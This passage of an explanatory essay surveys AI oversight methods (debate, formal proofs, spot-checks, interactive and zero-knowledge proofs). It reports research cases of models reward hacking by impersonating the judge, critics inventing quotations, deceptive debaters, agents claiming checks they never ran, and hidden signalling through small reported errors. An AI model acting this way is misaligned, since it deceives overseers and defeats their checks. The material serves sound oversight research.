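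Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model, which also had not read the story, chose the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate | Likelihood ratio of a verdict after debate |
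|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 3.2 |

People who had read the story answered such questions correctly about 89% of the time, so debate nearly closed the gap for human judges. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. An inspector could similarly accept confident verdicts and order a physical test for the rest.

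In both studies, skill had opposite effects in debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 46% of judges' errors occurred because the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In their consultancies, 52% of errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often.

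A persuasive debater may still be dishonest. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran debate tournaments about stories hidden from the judge, and only the most persuasive debating instructions survived each round. Higher-ranked instructions generally led to more accurate verdicts. But in one example run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations. An overseer who selects AI debaters by how often they win should therefore keep testing whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

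The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look better than it should, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary AI assistant does not do. Open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison. An inspector whose AI is usually right might do better by accepting its answer than by holding a debate in which one side is always wrong.

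### What a verified quotation establishes

Judges in these experiments could not read the story, but they could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues' software labelled a quotation verified only if it exactly matched the text, and they told judges to trust nothing else. Without that check, they point out, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judge would then have no way to choose between two fluent accounts.

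Verifying a quotation shows that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the conclusion. The opposing AI can help the overseer judge whether they do. If the bracket's file reads "no defect beyond a hairline crack at the upper bolt hole", one AI can truthfully quote "no defect", and the other can quote the rest.

To apply this to the bracket, a person or machine would have to run the matching software inside the maker's archive and report only whether each quotation matched. The inspector would have to trust that person or machine, but only to match quotations, which is much simpler than judging the bracket. Each quotation would also reveal a little of the file, which the maker might not allow.

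Web pages raise fewer problems of access. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructed an AI arguing about factual claims to mark the evidence it used and give the address of the source, so that others could look it up. Evidence inside the model is the hardest to access. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may know things that no tool can easily cite or verify. If an AI judges the bracket from patterns in its weights, a debate about its judgement lacks the quotations that made these experiments work.

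### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate helped with stories the judge could not read partly because the debaters showed the judge the right passages. Testing whether debate also helps a judge reason requires problems with no hidden evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

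Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a likely reason for such mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well they identified correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

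Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. Neither condition held in either of these pairings, so the results from all five pairings can't show which condition matters more. A single critique, which takes less compute, worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

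These findings point to a problem when the overseer can't see the evidence. If an opposing AI says that file 83 records a crack, an inspector who can't open file 83 can only weigh one AI's word against another's. Verified quotations or a physical test would give the inspector something to check, but without either, the inspector is in the same position as the judges who merely summarised.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can change a judge's mind. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the debates. In the experiment where individuals judged a debate about the question they had to answer, accuracy rose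 from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain.

The improvement is modest. Verdicts from judges who are right 57.6% of the time on two-way questions have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, well below the 5.3 and 7.3 from human judges of hidden-story debates. Topics and participants also differed, so the lack of a text to quote may explain only part of the gap. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

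Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who wants an AI to judge debates therefore has to test that particular model.

### Training AI systems on debates

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way of training AI systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this on mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model to produce solutions that a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, would accept. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that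 impersonated the judge into its solutions about 90% of the time.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly. Its larger benefit was that accuracy didn't collapse as training went on, which matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

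The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote so much that the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge by default unless developers impose some such restriction. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticising. The judge was easily swayed even though it could see the solution. An inspector who can't see the source would be even easier to mislead, so quotation checks have to cover critics as well as the AI they criticise.

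### Comparing oversight with simple deference

A judge can also score well without overseeing the AI system. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, an early success of this kind of research, people who discussed questions with an unreliable assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiment's transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they had not questioned the assistant at all, and those who answered correctly had taken fewer turns on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's.

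That strategy can beat either party alone even if no one detects an error in the AI's reasoning. It also stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows. The explanation doesn't fit Bowman and colleagues' other task, which used long stories that participants had no time to read. It also doesn't account for the gains from debates about hidden stories, where judges had almost no knowledge of their own.

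Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test of one-turn debates with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own score. In their main study, participants who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A trial of any oversight method for brackets should therefore include a group of inspectors who accept the AI's verdict without checking it, to show whether the other inspectors' work improves accuracy.

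### Errors that nobody can locate

In the cases discussed so far, the opponent has always been able to point to the flaw. Irving and colleagues' theoretical version of debate relies on this. One AI splits a long argument into parts, the opponent picks a part to contest, and they repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for a person to judge. In principle, a person could settle disputes about arguments far too long to read.

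A dishonest AI can defeat this procedure with what Beth Barnes in 2020 called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and the dishonest AI claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those assertions is false. Both AIs can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. To win, the opponent must choose a range that contains a factor, and neither AI can practically find one if the number is large enough.

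A stress analysis divided into 10,000 pieces could hide an error in the same way. The opponent might have good reason to distrust the overall result but be unable to find the faulty piece. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

The original theory avoided the problem by assuming that the honest debater had practically unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a far more powerful opponent. But the AI must write out its complete argument in steps a person could judge, which loses much of the benefit of examining only the disputed part.

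### Betting on the parts of an argument

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely these claims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then chooses a claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge.

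Suppose the prover makes ten claims, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold, and one is false, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the conclusion has no chance at all. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for some claim, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

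0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If the prover can't find the flaw either, it has no bet that it can expect to gain from, so obfuscation no longer helps it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always keep a dishonest prover's average gains small, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed grows roughly eightfold with every extra claim in a split, so each split must produce only a few claims.

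An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, and the claim is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of 1,000 steps to be right has a ρ of 1,000, because a one-in-a-thousand doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion fail every time, if exactly one step is always wrong.

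Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but it may also defeat true ones. An argument that a bracket is safe could pass such a debate if it rests on many separate load tests, but might fail if it rests on a single long calculation, even a perfect one. This resembles the FAA's practice of not relying on stress analysis without physical tests. For an aircraft part, rejecting a true safety argument is probably better than accepting a false one.

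The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised debaters. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The proof also assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that a person can judge the last one. If the last claim is about the contents of a file that no person may open, the debate cannot end.

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the AI has some freedom in what it says along the way. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which one AI reports a long series of probabilities and its opponent may challenge any that are inaccurate. Because the protocol tolerates small errors, the AI can report each number slightly too high or too low and still win. In their model, the AI can use these small errors to pass the judge information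 about something other than the question under debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The AI is again selecting what to say, here from statements that all pass the accuracy check. An inspector may therefore get a correct verdict on the bracket and still form an impression of the maker or its competitors that one of the AIs chose to give.

### If neither debater has the evidence, or both trust the same fake

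Debate helps with hidden evidence because both AIs have seen it. But if a test rig returned only the word "pass" and kept no readings, neither AI can show what load the rig applied. They can argue about how such rigs usually behave, and a judge who must pick a winner will decide on those general arguments rather than on what happened in this test. The judge needs a third option, "not established", so that the inspector knows to order another test.

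If only one AI has seen the rig's output, that AI can select results as freely as before. Its opponent can ask awkward questions, but it can't supply the missing failures that made the likelihood ratio 17 in the example above. To benefit from debate, the inspector would have to have the rig send its full output to both AIs. Similarly, the maker would have to let an AI it doesn't control search every file in its archive.

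A false source that both AIs accept is harder to deal with, because the debate may show no sign of a problem. Every quotation from a forged certificate would pass the matching software. More rounds or more persuasive debaters would not help, just as adding models to a panel does not help when they have all read the same forged certificate.

The debaters can also share a mistake learned in training. Khan et al. and Carro et al. each used copies of a single model for both sides of the debate. If that model learned a wrong rule, the copy arguing that the bracket is unsafe has no more reason to question it than the copy defending the bracket. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, though their errors overlap too.

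An opponent with a reason to attack the certificate might still expose it if the opponent can check records outside the maker's files. In the AOG Technics fraud, a debater could have used outside records to look for the employees AOG had invented. With only AOG's own paperwork, it would have had nothing to compare that paperwork with.

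## Claims the overseer can check piece by piece

A debate helps the inspector only if a second AI is able and willing to attack the first. Some claims need no opponent, because they come with something that anyone can check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime by presenting two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The factors were very hard to find by hand, but anyone can multiply them in a few minutes and confirm the result without trusting Cole.

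Cole's factors are a certificate, which is something supplied with a claim that lets anyone check the claim, regardless of how its author found it. A prime number has no such factors, so a false claim that a number is composite can pass only if the person multiplying them makes a mistake. An overseer with a certificate can check the AI's claim without relying on its track record or seeing its reasoning.

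Part of the AI's case for the bracket could be a stress calculation that the inspector can check. Stress software turns the bracket into a large system of equations and solves them to find how far each point moves under load. Solving them is the slow step. If the AI provides the equations and its solution, the inspector's own computer can put the solution back into the equations and see whether they balance, which is much quicker. This would catch an AI that made up its results, but not one that gave the bracket the wrong thickness, because a correct solution to the wrong equations also balances.

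Claims about the maker's files are harder to check. One page that records a crack is enough to prove that the files record a defect, but someone has to go through every page to prove that they record none.

### Proofs too long to read

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but it can take people a long time to check. Mathematicians spent months verifying Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 129 pages long. With a proof assistant, a computer does the checking. The author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

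Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, using the proof assistant Lean. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take 150 days, but nobody has to, because Lean's kernel checks them all, and nothing in Claude's hidden reasoning can make an invalid step valid.

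The reader still has to trust the kernel. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model exploited a kernel bug, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof. A mathematician who stumbled on one would probably notice the absurd result, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn to look for them. A second, independently written checker reduces the risk because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each.

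The reader also has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Most claims overseers care about are much harder to state.

### Proofs about software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which bombard a program with unusual inputs to make it crash. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed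 internal check. This holds within a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system. These properties are much narrower than "this software is secure", since a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report from OpenNET, explains that software automatically converted existing fuzz tests into the formal statements. This is a good safeguard because it left Claude little room to choose statements that were easy to prove. The proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, so a person could realistically review only the statements and the models of the machine.

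Keles regards those models as a large part of what users must still trust. Working with compiled code removes one source of error, the compiler that translates a program into machine instructions. But Keles would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved, much as Zhao asks companies to do for claims about AI agents. One bug in CompCert, a compiler famous for its formal proof, was missed because a specification left something out, and another because the proof relied on a false axiom. Keles finds a bug report easier to believe than a proof of correctness because a person can review the report directly, while one mistake in the definitions can undermine a proof that covers every possible input.

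Reviewing the definitions takes skilled people a long time. The cryptography company Succinct found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and theorem statements was the main human bottleneck, ahead of the proofs. Staff had to compare each line with the informal meaning in a research paper, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions to make them legible.

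A proof can also be valid when the formal specification doesn't capture what the person asked for. Suppose someone asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, so the proof checker is right to accept the proof, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

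In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often programs pass a proof checker when little has been proved about them. Following another team's method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a set of 164 short programming tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a separate specification. The 94.7% figure exaggerates the problem, because a requirement written directly into the program can be just as meaningful, and the original method didn't require such statements. Still, an overseer who heard only "99.1% verified" would badly overestimate what the checker had established.

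Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs with valid proofs still failed hidden tests, most likely because the specification missed part of the task. A fault in the tests or in the translation to the final programming language could also be the cause.

### Whether a computer's proof is more than its word

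Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what a person learns from a proof that nobody has read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (Thomas Tymoczko, 1979) argued that this was a new kind of proof, because no mathematician could read through and check it. Anyone who believed the theorem had to trust that the computer had run correctly, which can only be established by experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Mathematicians who cite a computer's result also rely on a source, and need evidence that it is reliable.

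Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Like Reid, he held that people may trust a source by default, and he applied this to computers as well as human speakers. On his view, seeing the result on a screen gives a person access to the theorem but isn't part of the justification for believing it. Someone who learns a theorem from a computer can therefore know it a priori (with a justification that doesn't rely on observation), just as someone who worked through the proof does.

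The inspector doesn't have to settle the nature of mathematical knowledge, but does have to know who ran the checker. If the AI reports that Lean accepted its proof, the inspector has only the AI's word, and AI agents often claim checks that they did not carry out. An inspector who runs Lean doesn't need the AI to be honest and relies instead on an instrument, which is closer to Tymoczko's description. Lean is an unusually good instrument because the same small program has checked many other people's proofs and anyone can examine its code. Burge's default trust might extend to such a checker, though less easily to the AI.

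### Checking a random sample

Many claims that lack a certificate a computer can check in full can still be broken into parts that a person can check one at a time. If there are 10,000 parts, the overseer may have time to check only a few dozen.

Suppose that whenever the whole claim is false, at least 10% of its parts are false. A part drawn at random then passes with a probability of at most 0.9, and 29 parts all pass with a probability of at most

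0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So 29 random checks catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. If only one part in 1,000 is false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the fraction of false parts.

| Share of parts that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
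| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If true claims always pass, 29 passes have a likelihood ratio of about 21 in the first row, which raises the inspector's confidence from 80% to nearly 99%. In the last row the ratio is 1.03, and the confidence stays at about 80%. An inspector who hears that an AI's report passed 29 spot checks therefore can't interpret the result without knowing how widely a false claim's errors would spread.

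The AI has to finalize its list of parts before the inspector draws a sample from it, and must not be able to predict which parts will be drawn. Otherwise it can hide the bad parts, as the maker's AI did when it chose which three load tests to show.

### Deciding when enough checks have passed

Zhang and colleagues turn the random check of a conference schedule into a complete procedure. The organizer first lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap. In each round, the AI supplies the records for one randomly drawn requirement, and the organizer compares them with the originals.

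The organizer also keeps a score, which starts at 1. After each pass, the organizer divides it by the highest probability a false claim could have of passing that check. With ten requirements that probability is 0.9, so each pass multiplies the score by about 1.11. The organizer accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of accepting a false claim that the organizer will tolerate. For δ = 5% the threshold is 20, which takes 29 passes to reach. The organizer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if time runs out before the score reaches the threshold.

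Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim reaches the threshold with a probability of at most δ, however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. The core of the proof is short. When the claim is false, the score rises to score / 0.9 with a probability of at most 0.9 and otherwise falls to 0, so on average the next score is at most

0.9 × (score / 0.9) + 0.1 × 0 = score

A score that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The organizer can also ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, as long as random draws continue at a known rate. If only half the rounds include a random draw, each pass counts for about half as much, and the organizer needs 59 passes to reach 20.

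The procedure allows for human mistakes in checking. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability c, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check becomes 1 − c(1 − 0.9), so each passed check is slightly weaker evidence for the claim. Mistakes do more harm to true claims, because a single misreading can cause one to be rejected. The table assumes ten requirements, δ = 5% and an AI that always supplies the right records.

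| Chance that the organizer carries out a check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last column is a worst case in which every mistake leads to a rejection. Many real mistakes would be harmless, so the organizer would accept more true claims than the column shows. Even so, a review made of many small checks needs a checker who is right almost every time.

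Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and an organizer who is right 90% of the time, the schedule needs more than 300 passes, against a budget of 20 rounds. Random draws are a poor choice for this task, because going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a single conflict 1% of the time, if the organizer's mistakes were independent. Sampling saves work when a false claim is false in many places, or when each check covers a large part of the claim.

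Freivalds' check, a test of matrix multiplication, which makes up much of a stress analysis, has the second property. To check that two large tables of numbers multiply to a third, a person multiplies each side by the same random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes far less arithmetic than the full product. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it survives five rounds at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare someone using five of these short checks, who could accept a false product 3.3% of the time after allowing for slips, with someone who multiplies the tables in full, gets it right 93.8% of the time, and could accept a false product the other 6.2%. These error rates are assumed, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

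### When another AI asks the questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a weaker AI questioned a stronger one about its answer to an exam question. They counted how often the weaker AI accepted the original answer unchanged. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

| Questions | AI that answered | AI that questioned | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
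|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence on the easier questions but useless on the harder ones, perhaps because Haiku lacked the knowledge to challenge the hard answers. On the easier questions, when the researchers told Sonnet to defend an answer it knew was wrong, Haiku accepted the answer 6% of the time. The rate rose to 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model, but chance could explain the increase.

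These questioners chose their challenges freely, and no rule fixed the chance that a false answer would fail. The schedule's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them.

Developers can also train an AI to produce work that a weaker system can check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weak model (the verifier) will accept, while the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Kirchner and others, which found that this training made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. They also cite the self-proving models of Amit and others, which learn to prove to a fixed checking procedure that their answers are correct. With high probability, the procedure rejects a false answer from any model, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the training, which only affects how often the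 model proves a true answer.

### Computations that consult an outside source

When a single false part can make a claim false, random checks must cover many parts to be likely to find it. In the 1980s and 1990s, theorists found a way around this for ordinary computations by encoding them so that one error changes almost the whole encoding. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less passes through a list of 1,000 numbers, and changing one number gives a different polynomial. Two such polynomials agree at no more than 999 points, so a random point from a range of a million will show a difference at least 99.9% of the time. Interactive proofs use this idea to let a weak verifier check a powerful prover's long computation with a few random questions. A proof system is sound if false claims rarely pass, and complete if true claims usually pass.

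To apply this, the verifier needs a mathematical rule for every step of the computation, but AI systems often depend on answers that follow no rule the verifier can write down. Theorists call the source of such answers an oracle, which is an outside source that a computation can query but not inspect, such as a person, a laboratory test or the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, where only a human reader can judge whether each passage is correct. An AI could encode its list of these judgments as a polynomial, but the verifier could still catch a false judgment only by comparing it with the reader's real opinion of that passage.

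Suppose an AI puts 1,000 brackets through a test rig and may call the batch safe only if all of them pass. One fails, but the AI records it as a pass and does everything else honestly. Its account is internally consistent, so only repeating that bracket's test would expose the false record. A verifier who can repeat only 100 tests has a 10% chance of including that one.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method avoids this for every source. The proof concerns computations that can query a random oracle, whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, at every step. No proof system can verify all such computations while querying the oracle far less often than the computation does. Letting the verifier question the prover over many rounds doesn't help, and neither does assuming that a dishonest prover has limited computing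 power. Real sources are more predictable than coin tosses, so a method might still work for a particular one.

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when someone changes a small fraction, ε, of the oracle's answers. The verifier can then proceed as follows:

1. The prover commits to a list of the questions it asked and the answers it received.
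2. An interactive proof shows that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier puts a random sample of the questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false, so a sample of about 3/ε answers will probably include a false one. Unlike debate, this doesn't require an equally capable second AI to argue for the truth.

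Suppose a batch passes if at least 900 of 1,000 brackets survive, and only 700 do. To get the batch approved, an AI would have to falsify at least 200 results, or 20%, and repeating 14 randomly chosen tests would catch it 95% of the time. If 899 survive, it has to falsify only one result, and sampling would rarely catch it. Close decisions are therefore hard to check by sampling, and so are decisions under rules that reject after a single failure, as safety rules often do. The stability condition for prover-estimator debate has a similar effect.

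Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against honest mistakes but does little for an all-or-nothing rule. If the rig tests each of the 1,000 brackets five times and the majority decides, an AI can hide one bad bracket by falsifying three of the 5,000 results. To catch this with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to repeat about 5,000 tests, so it would save no work. The verifier must also be able to repeat a test, which is impossible if the first one bent the bracket.

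The other solution needs no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to ask only one question. Any database can in principle be converted into such an oracle, but someone with the whole database has to answer questions about the converted version, and the verifier has to trust them to answer correctly.

The prover must not learn in advance which answers the verifier will sample. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) show how a prover can send a single short proof for a robust computation while a key known only to the verifier determines the sample. They also prove that a fixed public procedure cannot replace this secret key while using few questions and a short public set-up, even for a simple majority vote. If the source signs each answer, the computation does not need to be robust.

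### Questioning a model that forgets the last question

A dishonest prover could also adjust each answer to fit the verifier's earlier questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by resetting the model between questions, which would be impossible with a human witness. The verifier saves the model's state, asks for one piece of its work, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on that question.

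For robust computations, this method needs no cryptography and much less work from the verifier than the protocols of Chen and colleagues. Guan and colleagues tested it on computations that called a small program for recognising handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 calls, with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The method reduced the time less than the number of calls. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million calls, and took an eighth of the time at 67 million.

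Guan and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the model has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent could keep track of the questions by writing to a notes file or messaging another agent. The verifier also has to control the machine the model runs on, because an inspector who talks to the bracket maker's AI over the internet can't confirm that anyone has rewound it.

### The right to open any piece

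The methods in this section let an overseer accept a claim after looking at very little of the evidence, but only if the overseer can choose which part. Suppose the maker lets the inspector read 200 of its 240 files and withholds the rest. If every record of a crack is in the withheld files, all 200 will pass whether or not the bracket is sound. An inspector who can open any 29 of the 240 files, chosen at random on the day of the inspection, learns much more. If a tenth of the files recorded defects, the inspector would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. A maker worried about secrecy might prefer this arrangement, because it exposes only 12% of its files.

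The draw is likely to miss a rare defect. If only one of the 240 files records a crack, a draw of 29 has a 12% chance of including it, and the inspector would have to open 228 files to have a 95% chance of finding it. The inspector could also accept a forged file as real.

An inspector can't check some hidden evidence piece by piece, such as readings that a rig never kept or a judgement based on patterns in a model's weights. Confidential files can be divided into pieces, but secrecy law may stop the maker from showing the inspector even one. The inspector would then need someone with access to draw the sample, or a cryptographic proof that shows the files pass a given check without revealing their contents.

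## Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. A game with two pieces of metal shows how it can work.

Suppose a maker claims that it can tell alloy A from alloy B, which look identical to the inspector, but won't explain how. The inspector has a sample of each and knows which is which. They toss a coin to choose which sample to hand over, and the maker identifies it in another room. A maker that can't tell the alloys apart has a 50% chance of being right once, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector has good reason to believe the claim. But they know no more about the method than before, because they knew which sample they had handed over each time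 and could have written out all 20 answers themselves.

The maker is the prover here, and the inspector is the verifier. Soundness protects the verifier from a prover who lies, and zero knowledge protects the prover from a verifier who wants the secret. A verifier could cheat by handing over a third sample whose alloy they don't know and getting the maker to identify it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a stricter definition of zero knowledge, which the simple game fails. Even a verifier who breaks the rules must learn nothing, meaning that a program without the secret could produce a record almost indistinguishable from what the verifier saw.

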